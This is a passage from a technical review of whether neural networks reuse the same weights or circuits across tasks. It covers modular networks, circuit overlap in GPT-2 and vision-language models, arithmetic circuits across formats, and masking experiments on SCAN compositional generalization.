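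These results suggest that networks can fail to reuse functions even when reuse would reduce the error. In the double-addition task, sharing an adder makes no difference to the error, but in these experiments perfect specialization gave a lower error and training still didn't find it. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* offers a possible reason. If one module happens to learn a broadly useful strategy early on, sending more inputs through it reduces the error in the short term, and the other modules get less training. The paper's method therefore adds a training objective that pushes each input towards a single module and spreads the inputs across all modules. This prevents collapse, but it doesn't identify which inputs need the same operation.

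Mittal and colleagues gave their networks new data at every training step, so their results provide little evidence about how many examples a network needs, which is where Csordás and colleagues expected reuse to help.

### Fewer examples, if the modules fit the task

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, compared how much data modular and monolithic networks need. They modeled a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, a common simplification, and predicted that the number of examples a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the number of independent dimensions in the input. If ten points are enough to trace a curve in one dimension, a grid of the same density has 100,000 points in five dimensions and a billion in nine.

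Now suppose the target is a sum of several functions, each of which depends on only a few directions in the input. A modular network with the same form has one module per function, and each module receives only a low-dimensional projection of the input. For networks with fewer parameters than data points, Boopathy and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for a given error no longer depends on the input's dimension. For larger networks, the expected error still rises with the dimension, but only linearly. The result assumes that the network adds up the modules' outputs and that the task has the same structure.

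Trained networks didn't automatically get this advantage. In one experiment, where the target was a sum of sine waves along different directions in the input, a modular network trained from random starting weights needed more examples than a monolithic network to reach the same error. Boopathy and colleagues take this as a sign that modular networks are hard to optimize. The modules had the right form for the task, but each also had to find its direction.

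The researchers therefore chose the starting directions before the main training. Their method adjusts each direction so that a model can fit the training data along it with the smallest possible weights. A model should need larger weights along a wrong direction because the data look irregular from there. With these starting directions, the modular network needed fewer examples than either of the others, and its modules lined up with the true ones. But the number of examples it needed still grew with the dimension, contrary to the theory.

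In a nonlinear version of the task, each module's input was the distance from a point instead of a position along a direction. Here the ordinary modular network had a lower test loss than the monolithic one (0.555 versus 1.302), and the new method reduced the loss to 0.393. So a modular design can help or hurt even in closely related tasks, depending on how easily training finds the right inputs for its modules.

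These savings come from specialization, because every module in the theory has its own parameters. The sine-wave network learns each component separately, so if two components were the same function along different directions, it would learn that function twice. A single module used for both could learn from the examples of both, so reuse should further reduce the data needed, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

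More recent results also favour modular networks when the modules suit the task. *Hierarchical and Modular Network on Non-prehensile Manipulation in General Environments* (2025) trained simulated robots to move objects without grasping them. After training, two modular controllers succeeded in 75.6% and 70.9% of attempts, while a monolithic network reached 49.8% and an attention-based network 43.9%. The paper attributes part of the gain to module reuse, although success rates alone can't separate reuse from other benefits of the design. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compared three architectures on a toy function-learning task and found that only the modular one generalized far outside the training range.

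*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) studies a small network that chooses between large, pretrained expert models. The small network might have a million parameters and each expert more than a billion, so training only the small one takes far fewer examples than retraining a single model on all the data. But this calculation assumes the ideal case, in which the experts have already specialized in separate kinds of data. The networks in the experiments of Mittal and colleagues had to specialize on their own, and they mostly failed to do so.

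### Choosing weights for each input

Two papers from 2026 attribute the problem to how training stores functions. One, *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, argues that optimizing a network's behaviour doesn't by itself organize its weights for selective reuse. It proposes the goal of "addressable reuse", in which each function keeps an identifiable set of weights that the network can use in any context. This is a design argument rather than a test, but it is consistent with the double-addition result, where no single set of weights served as the adder.

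*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) proposes a design of this kind. Each layer has a library of small weight components, and for every input the network works out which few of them to combine:

W(x) = g₁(x) A₁ + g₂(x) A₂ + …

Here A₁, A₂ and so on are the components, and the numbers g(x) are mostly zero. Training then mainly changes the selected components, so different inputs can share a component without changes to the whole layer.

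The design lets a network reuse the same weights, but it would not automatically solve the double-addition problem. Each component responds to a pattern across the input units. For a first-layer component to be used for both a+b and c+d, its pattern over the units for a and b would have to match its pattern over the units for c and d. This is the same as requiring block B to equal block A, which the network would still have to learn.

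## Where reuse has been found in pretrained language models

Csordás and colleagues drew their conclusion from fairly small networks, each trained from scratch on a narrow problem. A pretrained language model is trained on a huge variety of text that involves the same operations, and its attention heads can fetch data from any position without extra weights. Both differences should make reuse more likely, and several studies have found it. Most of these studies look for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular behaviour, by changing the activity inside the model rather than masking weights.

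### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks that look quite different, using GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads. In the first task, the prompt describes Matthew and Robert at school and Robert giving a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the second, called Colored Objects, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of the pencil.

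They found both circuits by path patching. They started with two prompts that differed in one detail, such as who gives the ring, and so had different right answers. They ran the model on one prompt but gave a single head the output it had produced on the other. They held the later heads at their original values, so the change could not affect the answer through them. If the model's preference for the right name dropped, the head mattered. They then searched in the same way for the heads that influenced this first group, and worked back towards the input. The feedforward blocks were free to respond to each change, so the two main circuits consist only of attention heads.

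In the first task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to steer the mover heads away from Robert. The mover heads copy whatever they attend to into the answer, so they copy Matthew, the only other name. A "negative mover" head also lowers the probability of "Robert" directly. In Colored Objects, similar heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, but then heads called content gatherers steer the mover heads towards the right item instead of away from the wrong one. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy unchanged.

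The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either one, or 78%. The first circuit alone had the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, and the second alone had three content gatherers. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

Merullo and colleagues also examined two less similar tasks, choosing a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital. Those circuits shared 17 to 25% of their components with the circuits for the first two tasks. These percentages are fractions of one circuit, whereas the 78% is a fraction of the union of both. As a fraction of one circuit, the overlap between the two main tasks would be 25 of 28 heads, or 89%. The researchers chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so the high overlap can't be taken as typical for pairs of tasks.

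Merullo and colleagues then intervened on GPT-2 Medium to test whether the shared parts work together in the same way. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave the movers no useful signal. Forcing the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

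The accuracy gain is limited evidence, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because the researchers did not alter those heads. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The connection between inhibition and copying therefore works on a prompt without names.

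The intact model, however, did not use this connection to choose the colour. The researchers had to supply the routing, as with the copied weights in the double-addition network. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so the gatherers have little or no room to feed the inhibition heads. If they are right, depth prevents reuse here as it does in a×b×c.

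The overlap shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. GPT-2 Large had five heads on both lists, and GPT-2 XL had none. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the ten heads from the first task also acted as movers in the second, and one acted as a negative mover in both. The model seems to have many heads that can copy and to rely on different ones for different tasks. This is closer to the spare adders in the double-addition network than to a single shared routine. The analysis was preliminary and covered only the last step of each circuit.

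*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports similar reuse in contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour material from its prompt. Searches on tasks with different relations between words found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a component that also worked on other kinds of relation. Finding different heads for two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the tasks use separate mechanisms.

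### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Merullo and colleagues compared tasks that share a strategy. Giving a model the same sum in two forms is a closer counterpart to double addition. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems written in digits, such as 44 + 22, and on the same problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words.

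To find the circuit for each format, they paired every problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two prompts, measured at the last position, by its estimated influence on the model's preference between its two answers. This approximation, called attribution patching, avoids a separate run for every neuron. The circuit for a format consisted of the 1% of feedforward neurons with the highest scores.

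Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Average IoU with the digit circuit fell in the same order, from 0.145 for English to 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. For circuits of equal size, an IoU of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in one also belong to the other.

The overlap of about a quarter for English could be read as evidence for or against reuse. In the shuffled-digit experiment, Csordás and colleagues took an overlap of less than 20% as clear evidence against reuse. A quarter is not much higher, and the overlaps for Spanish and Italian are only about a seventh and an eighth. But two random 1% subsets would have an IoU of only 0.005, and the IoU for English is almost 30 times as high. Partial reuse seems the fairest description.

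The models with more overlap were also better at the verbal problems. The correlation across models was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. A model almost always got an individual problem wrong if the problem barely engaged the digit circuit. If the problem engaged the circuit strongly, the model might still fail for another reason.

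de Varda and colleagues also checked this by direct intervention. While a model read the version with the opposite sign, they gave the neurons in the digit circuit the activity they had on the original. The problems on which this restored more of the original preference tended to be the ones the model solved. The association was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and it was much weaker when they replaced random neurons.

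It remains unclear whether sharing makes the models accurate. When a model gets most problems in a format wrong, attribution patching traces how it produced wrong answers, so low overlap could be a result of the errors rather than their cause. The researchers partly addressed this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, by choosing samples on which it was right 80% of the time in every format. The circuit found for any one format then predicted which problems the model solved in any other, as expected if the formats share an arithmetic mechanism.

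The method also misses neurons that help with addition but respond to the numbers in the same way whether the sign is plus or minus. Their activity doesn't differ between the two operations, so they score zero. The "digit circuit" therefore includes only the neurons that distinguish addition from subtraction near the answer, and how much the rest overlap is unknown. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure whether two formats engage the same units but not what those units compute.

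Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found more evidence of reuse by comparing the connections between components instead of comparing neurons. They tested five language models on short expressions such as 2 × 1 + 3, written in digits and in words, and kept the 2.5% of connections that mattered most for each task. The overlap between tasks was generally low, but it was relatively high between calculation in digits and calculation in words.

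The experiments also included a control that the double-addition study lacked, in which the models received the same expressions in digits but had to spell them out in words without calculating. The spelling circuit was not especially similar to the calculation circuit. The circuits apparently depended more on the required operation than on the vocabulary of the input, contrary to the claim that sharing depends mostly on where inputs and outputs are.

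The two results may still be compatible. In the double-addition network, c and d had their own input weights. In a language model, digits and number words have different embeddings but pass through the same layers, and attention can bring either to the same component. Calculating and spelling were also not completely separate, since the spelling circuit in Llama-3.1-8B did reasonably well on calculation. Kisako and colleagues attribute this to surplus connections in circuits of a fixed size.

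Reuse was limited even within arithmetic. To calculate 6 + 2 × 5, a person works out that 2 × 5 comes first. Kisako and colleagues asked the models only which term to calculate first, and found that the circuit for answering this question and the circuit for doing the calculation could not fully replace each other. Perhaps the models calculate without identifying the first term as a separate step.

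De Varda and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues that found a common circuit for digits and Spanish number words. They cite other studies that found circuits reused across languages, including the 2025 circuit-tracing work of Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic.

### The same question about a text and an image

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, are a harder test of reuse because the same problem can enter the model by two different paths, as typed characters or as a picture of them. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three such models, Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, on five tasks. In one, the model calculated 56 + 14 from text or from an image. In another, it counted the bananas in a written list or in a picture.

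Researchers looked for the smallest set of heads and neurons, or circuit, that preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when the other components took their activity from a different prompt. They compared the circuits for the text and image versions of each task, correcting the overlap for what random circuits of the same sizes would share. On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components.

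The overlap varied between stages of the computation. The components that processed the picture had practically no overlap with those that processed the text it replaced, which is unsurprising because pixels and words need different treatment. But the components that processed the question overlapped by only 12%, even though the question had the same words in both versions. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the overlap was 38%.

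Nikankin and colleagues then exchanged parts of the circuits for the image and text versions. Exchanging the components that processed the question, or those that produced the answer, caused little loss in performance. Exchanging the components that processed the data reduced performance to the level obtained with random components. The researchers concluded that different components did similar work on the question and the answer, which they call a form of redundancy.

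This is a fairly close analogue of double addition. A model receives the same task from two sources and largely uses different parts for steps that could be shared. Gemma-3's language component learned from images from the start of its training, so this separation isn't simply a result of adding vision to a finished text model.

But the exchange doesn't show how much duplication there is. The 12% of question components that the two circuits share might do most of the question processing, in which case the exchange would succeed because it left them in place. Replacing only the components that the circuits don't share would settle this. The deletion test of Csordás and colleagues would also help, by removing the question components used for text and measuring whether the model could still answer the same question about an image.

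As an image passes through the layers, its representation becomes more similar to that of the matching text, but only in later layers, after the question components have already drawn information from it. In a further experiment, Nikankin and colleagues inserted the activity of the image positions from a later layer into an earlier one. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap to text. The same treatment of the text prompts gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. This suggests a routing problem, in which components that work well on text could do more for images if the data reached them earlier in a suitable form. Similarly, in the double-addition network, c and d had to arrive in the same code as a and b before one adder could process both pairs.

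### Shared units and shared weights

Studies of circuits usually count heads, neurons or connections between components. Csordás and colleagues instead counted individual weights, because they regard units as "wires" that different functions can share.

A researcher could find complete reuse by counting units and almost none by counting weights in the same network. Suppose two layers have 2,000 units each, and two functions each depend on a random 1% of the four million weights between the layers. Every unit in the second layer has 2,000 incoming weights, so each function uses about 20 of them. Both functions therefore use practically every unit, and the overlap between units is close to 100%, but the IoU of the weights is only 0.005.

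The two tasks have 25 attention heads in common in GPT-2 Medium. This is good evidence that they use the same components for similar steps, but it doesn't show that they use the same weights within those heads. Each head has about 260,000 weights, and the name and colour tasks may depend on different ones.

The low overlap between text and image circuits is stronger evidence against shared weights than a high overlap would be for them. Each neuron and each head has its own weights, so functions that use no common neurons or heads can't share weights in those components. However, Nikankin and colleagues counted a head separately at each position in the question. If a head processed the third word in the text version and the fifth in the image version, they counted two components, though the head applied the same weights both times.

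This is also why some reuse is built into the architecture. A head that copies names from the beginning of a sentence can copy them from the end without learning anything new. A Transformer still has to learn to use the same head for different kinds of data, such as text and images, or to copy colours as well as names.

Studies find sharing more easily when they compare larger components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) divides circuits into a core that two tasks share and parts specific to one task. It found that entire feedforward blocks made up the vast majority of the shared core, and that the core was smaller under a second method of scoring components. One feedforward block in GPT-2 Medium has more than eight million weights, so two tasks that both need the same block may have little else in common.

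### What an overlap should be compared with

The lowest useful baseline for overlap between two tasks' important heads is the overlap expected by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares such heads, gives this as K²/N for two random lists of K heads in a model with N heads. In GPT-2 Medium, two lists of 20 would share about one head on average. The study also draws random heads from the same layers as the important ones, because important heads tend to cluster in certain layers, as the movers do in the later part of GPT-2 Medium. Drawing from the entire model would make any overlap look too impressive.

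Chance is a weak standard for judging overlap, however, because heads that copy words or detect repetition help with many tasks. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) notes that the heads for even unrelated tasks can overlap heavily. It recommends removing the heads for one task and measuring the damage to another. In its experiment, removing heads that a model used to recall facts hurt performance on the recall task more than three times as much as on a task in which the prompt conflicted with what the model had learned.

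In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, long strings of the letters B and C. They found the attention heads through which the number of each letter influenced the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then removed eight of these heads while the model answered questions about 16 written reports, such as whether more reports described an item as open than as closed. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 points when they removed eight heads selected on the reports themselves and 0.8 points when they removed random heads from the same layers.

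The strings and reports thus depended on some of the same heads, but those heads may have weighed the evidence or may only have helped to produce the word "yes" or "no", which both tasks required. The effect also depended on the pair of answers. Li and colleagues tested the same set of heads on 1,024 combinations of answer pair and letter order. Only 6% met their criteria for strong reuse, although failing them didn't mean that the heads had no effect. Results like these give no reason to presume reuse or its absence before testing a particular pair of tasks.

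Damage after removal is also limited as evidence of reuse. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined heads that a model needed for a task and that often contained readable information about it. Restoring their activity repaired the model on the same prompt. But transferring that activity to a different prompt had no effect, pushed the answer the wrong way, or did no better than controls. Two prompts can therefore need the same head even when its activity on one doesn't work on the other.

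### A test that both approaches could use

The most direct comparison would use a pretrained model that solves the same sums in digits and in words. One weight mask would be trained on the digit problems and another on the word problems, using only sums that the model gets right in both forms. The overlap between the digit mask and a second one trained on different digit problems would give the highest overlap to expect from the method. The overlap with a mask for an unrelated task, such as matching verbs to their subjects, would give a more realistic minimum than chance.

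The researchers would then delete the digit weights and test the word problems. They would have to leave the embeddings and output weights intact, because digits and number words use different weights there. A large drop in accuracy on the word problems, with little damage to the unrelated task, would be good evidence of shared weights for arithmetic. If accuracy stayed high, the model would have another set of weights that could add. To find out whether the intact model normally used those weights, the researchers would also need to intervene on its activity.

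Researchers could also apply path patching to the double-addition network. The version with copied weights would be a useful check, because its hidden layers are known to process both pairs in the same way. If patching showed high unit overlap in that version and nearly as much in the ordinary network, whose masks shared few weights, the apparent conflict between the two literatures would come largely from measuring overlap in units in one and in weights in the other.

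## The argument from missing reuse to failed generalization

Csordás and colleagues claim that missing reuse wastes weights and data and also prevents a network from applying familiar rules to new combinations. Their main evidence comes from SCAN, a set of artificial commands that Lake and Baroni created to test systematic generalization.

### SCAN and its splits

A network trained on SCAN translates commands built from 13 English words into sequences drawn from six actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP and "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, where LTURN is a left turn, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP four times. "And" joins two commands, and "after" joins them in reverse order. The grammar produces 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation, so anyone who has worked out what the words mean can translate all of them.

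SCAN is useful because researchers can divide its commands into training and test sets in different ways, called splits. In the simple split, Lake and Baroni put a random 80% of the commands in the training set, so the test data are IID. The best of the 180 recurrent architectures they tried got 99.8% of the test commands right. A similar network reached about 93% when trained on 4% of the commands, but only about 5% when trained on 1%.

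In the length split, the training set contains the 16,990 commands that require up to 22 actions, and the test set contains the other 3,920, which require 24 to 48. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25 actions, so it is in the test set, though the training set covers every word in it. The architecture that did best overall got 13.8% of the test commands right, and the best one for this split got 20.8%. Almost all of the first architecture's successes were on commands with the shortest action sequences in the test set. Those commands had 8 or 9 words, like the training commands with the longest answers. When the researchers gave the networks the correct length of each answer, the two scores rose to 23.6% and 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

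The add-primitive splits come closest to the example of the invented verb "dax". In the add-jump split, the training set contains "jump" by itself and every kind of command with the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". The test set contains the commands that combine "jump" with something else. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks averaged 100% accuracy on a random split and 12.5% on the jump split. The networks also failed when "around right" was missing from training, although the training data included "around left" and used "right" in other commands.

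### Two explanations for the same failure

Csordás and colleagues consider two reasons why a network might fail on "jump twice". The first, labeled (a), is that the network has learned the right method but hasn't connected the new word to it. The network may be able to repeat any verb it recognizes as a verb, but it has seen "jump" only in isolation, and nothing in training pushed it to represent "jump" the way it represents "walk".

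*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) traces this idea to Lake and Baroni, who linked the failure to the new verb's embedding. It did not become similar to the embeddings of the known verbs, so the network couldn't treat the new verb like the others.

The other explanation, (b), is that the network never learned a reusable rule. It may have learned patterns that determine when to output each action, such as one for "walk twice" and another for "run twice". A new combination is then a new pattern, which needs new weights. Only explanation (a) requires reuse, since under it all verbs must pass through the same weights for repetition.

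An ordinary test on the add-jump split can't distinguish the two, because both predict failure.

### Masking a network that can already solve everything

To separate them, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a small Transformer on the simple split, which contains commands of every kind, including "jump twice" and very long ones. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the training set of one of the harder splits. The mask keeps the weights that the network needs for that set, for example for "jump" alone and for all commands with the other verbs. They tested the masked network on the same split's test set. They left the word embeddings unmasked, so "jump" kept any similarity to the other verbs that it had acquired in training.

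The simple split is random, so the frozen network had probably already trained on about four fifths of the test commands. The experiment tests whether the weights that are enough for one set of commands are also enough for another set governed by the same rules, so it isn't a test of generalization in the usual sense.

Csordás and colleagues also trained masks on the full problem. On the harder splits, networks with these masks were much more accurate than networks with masks trained on the split. They plotted these accuracies but did not tabulate them. In the LSTM, masking on the add-jump training set changed the output layer most clearly, removing almost half of the weights leading to JUMP. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to detect particular cases in which JUMP is the right output, and that the last layer combined these cases.

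The masked networks still did better than networks trained from the start on the split alone. The appendix first calls this improvement marginal and a few sentences later calls the masked network's performance "significantly better". Whatever its size, the improvement shows that training on all the commands left something useful in the weights that the mask kept, or in the unmasked embeddings. If it came from the embeddings, that would suggest that missing links, explanation (a), caused part of the original failure. Csordás and colleagues claim only that (a) can't fully explain the failure.

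They ran a similar test on the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 kinds of school-style problem with easy, medium and hard examples. They used five of these: adding or subtracting, solving linear equations, differentiating, sorting numbers and collecting the terms of a polynomial. For each one, they trained a Transformer on all three levels, trained a mask on the easy examples, and tested the masked network on the hard ones. Accuracy was lower on every task than with a mask trained on all levels.

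The size of these drops means little. As Csordás and colleagues point out, the harder sets can include some easy problems, so a network that solved no truly hard problem would still score above zero. But the scores drop on each of five different kinds of problem.

### Would a network that follows rules survive the mask?

The training set of each split contains enough information to work out all the rules. Csordás and colleagues therefore argue that if a network applies the same rule with the same weights everywhere, a mask trained on that set should keep all the weights needed for the test set. Their inference from these results that the network is missing rules depends on this claim.

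But the penalty keeps only the weights needed on the training set, and examples can illustrate a rule without needing every weight the network uses to apply it. For example, suppose ten weights each carry a signal that the current verb is "jump" to the JUMP output, and the network outputs JUMP when the signals add up to at least 5. For the command "jump", each signal is 1, for a total of 10. In a long command, the network has to retain the verb for many steps, so each signal fades to 0.6, for a total of 6. Reuse is complete because the same ten weights produce the right answer in both cases.

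Suppose we train a mask on the add-jump training set. The only command there that requires JUMP is "jump" by itself, for which five weights are enough, so the penalty removes the other five. The masked network still gets "jump" right, with a total of 5, but it fails on the long command, where the total is 3. Someone might conclude from this that half the weights were for special combinations, although the original network had only one rule and always used all ten.

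Another possible explanation for the missing JUMP weights is that thousands of training commands need WALK, RUN and LOOK in all kinds of contexts, so the mask keeps more of the weights leading to those outputs. For JUMP, the network needs only enough weights to get one command right and to keep JUMP out of the others. A mask would probably keep fewer weights for JUMP whether the network followed a rule or matched patterns.

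The possibility isn't far-fetched, given the redundant input weights that had already made a mask delete an entire layer on SCAN.

A similar problem affects the length split. To produce the 40th action, a network must keep track of its place in the command for 40 steps or, in a Transformer, respond correctly to the encoding of position 40. When a mask is trained on answers of up to 22 actions, removing weights that matter only for later actions does not raise the training loss. Removing them would ruin long answers even in a network that handled "twice" with a single set of weights. Some hard mathematics problems presumably have more digits or terms than the easy ones, which would have the same effect.

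The SCAN experiment has no control like the double-addition network with copied weights. The obvious control is a network that generalizes well from the add-jump training set. If a mask trained on that set also severely degraded this network's performance, the test couldn't distinguish learned rules from learned patterns.

Researchers could also use a narrower target task, training the mask on every command except those containing "walk twice" and then testing it on those. "Walk" and "twice" would each appear in many other combinations, so training should keep the weights for both. If the network still failed on "walk twice", the case for weights that serve a single combination would be much stronger than it is now.

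### Nobody looked for the rules themselves

Lepori and colleagues raise a different objection. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on sets of commands but never on a subroutine within SCAN, such as a general "repeat" operation that turns "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. A network could have a subnetwork for that operation and still need other weights, for example to keep track of a long answer. The masked network's failure shows that something is missing, but not whether it is the repeat operation or something else.

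The objection is reasonable because Lepori and colleagues found separate subnetworks for subroutines in their image and language tasks. But each task had only two subroutines, combined in a much simpler way than in SCAN. Their results make it more plausible that a "repeat" subnetwork exists, but they are not direct evidence that it does.

Finding a subnetwork for "twice" would take some care because the word has no output by itself. The mask has to be trained on whole commands, so it would also include the weights that process the verb and produce the action. One could train a mask on "walk twice" and "run twice", then delete the weights in it that are in neither the mask for "walk" alone nor the mask for "run" alone. If that damaged "jump twice" as much as "walk twice", but "jump" still worked, the three verbs would depend on the same weights for repetition. If "jump twice" still worked,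 the network would have another way to repeat that verb.

### How much reuse does generalization require?

Even if the masks correctly showed that the networks lacked reusable rules, this would explain their failures on new combinations only if systematic generalization requires reuse. Csordás and colleagues state this premise almost as part of the definition.

The argument is too strong as a general claim. A network could learn "twice" separately for the first and second halves of a command, so that it uses different weights in "walk twice and run" and "run and walk twice". Like the network with two adders, it would have two copies of one operation, but both copies would have trained on "walk", "run" and "look". If "jump" reaches them in the same form as the other verbs, both can repeat it, and the network passes the add-jump test without any reuse between the halves.

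To pass the test, the weights that handle "jump twice" must have learned to repeat an action from examples with other verbs. Duplication is harmful when the training data lacks examples that one of the copies needs. In the four-number network whose second pair never needed a carry during training, the separate adder for that pair had no examples of carrying. So low reuse alone doesn't predict failure, because one also needs to know which cases each copy was trained on.

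*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports keeping reuse apart from composition here. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small Transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. In one version, there were six functions, each a random table that replaced every letter with another. The network read the function names and the string, and had to give the final result. They trained it on 80% of the possible sequences and tested it on the rest.

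The networks that learned only from final results scored zero on unseen sequences at every length from two to six functions. Networks that also learned to write out each intermediate string were almost always right.

There are 36 possible sequences of two functions, and about 29 were in the training set, so nearly every function would have appeared in both the first and the second place. A network with one copy of each function for the first step and another for the second could have solved all the unseen pairs without reuse. The networks that scored zero evidently hadn't learned to pass the result of one function to the next, which is a failure of composition. Pruthi and colleagues didn't examine the weights, so this is an inference from the design of the test.

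Reuse also isn't enough for generalization. For example, Lepori and colleagues describe a compositional system that mistakes a blue circle for a red one. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) cites several studies that found compositional representations in networks that didn't behave compositionally.

A network can also succeed on new combinations without composing anything. Pruthi and colleagues also used functions such as sorting a string, keeping only its vowels and finding its most frequent letter. Different sequences of these often amount to the same function. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, for example, sorting the string before or after finding that letter makes no difference. Networks that learned only from final results had 4% accuracy when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, and 70% when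 all of them were. These networks had mostly learned what whole sequences do, and did well on sequences that were new only in how they were written.

### A better subnetwork inside a failing network

Csordás and colleagues trained the mask in their test on the data that the network was supposed to generalize from. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a Transformer on one kind of sentence, then instead trained masks on a kind that was not in its training data, to find out whether some part of the network could already handle it.

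The network translated English sentences into Japanese or into logical forms, which spell out who did what to whom. In the training sentences, a phrase such as "on the table" only ever described a direct object, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". One generalization set put such phrases on indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") and another put them on subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). Kumon and Yanaka used part of each set to train the mask and the rest to test it. The average accuracies over three runs, in percent, were:

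| Task | New position of the phrase | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Logical forms | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical forms | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

The whole network got nearly 100% on ordinary test sentences, and the subnetworks got 94% to 100%. The masks kept roughly half to two thirds of the weights in most layers. So deleting a large part of the network made it better at sentences it had never trained on, which suggests that the deleted weights had been interfering.

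Neither of Csordás and colleagues' explanations describes this situation well. The network had learned something that worked for the new sentences, but also something that interfered. This interpretation is uncertain because mask training used examples of the new pattern, and masks can create abilities as well as find them. The last row of the table is some evidence against that concern, since a mask that could easily build a solution from whatever weights were available should have scored higher than 12.4%.

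Kumon and Yanaka then asked whether the better subnetwork relied on grammar. They used LEACE, a technique that changes a network's internal activity so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen piece of information from it. When they erased information about where phrases begin and end, the accuracy of the subnetworks for indirect objects fell to almost zero, which indicates that these subnetworks depended on syntax.

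Kumon and Yanaka next erased only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects. A subnetwork that built its answer from the structure of the sentence would need this information, so it should have failed completely. Accuracy fell, but much less than before. The subnetwork must have had some other way to get many of the sentences right, which they call a non-compositional solution. In translation, accuracy after the erasure had mostly levelled off by the 200th pass through the training data, while the intact subnetwork's accuracy kept rising until training ended at pass 500. They infer that the non-compositional solution came early and the syntactic one developed slowly.

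In the subject sentences, erasing the information about phrases on subjects did nearly as much damage as erasing all phrase boundaries. Erasing the information about phrases on direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially for logical forms. The subnetwork apparently relied too heavily on information about direct objects, the only position where such phrases occurred in training.

Because the subnetwork was highly accurate, the network's failure on new combinations didn't mean that it lacked suitable weights, as one might conclude from explanation (b). But that accuracy didn't show that the subnetwork followed rules, so part of (b) still stands. Kumon and Yanaka tested only a small network on artificial sentences, and they note that the results may not carry over to larger models.

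### Explanations from the training data

Other explanations focus on the training data instead of the weights. Nothing in the add-jump training set contradicts the hypothesis that "jump" never combines with other words, so a network can treat it as an isolated command without making training errors. According to Moisio and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that some tests are unfair because the training data don't support the generalization the tests require. Moisio and colleagues consider that standard too strict, but agree that the data matter.

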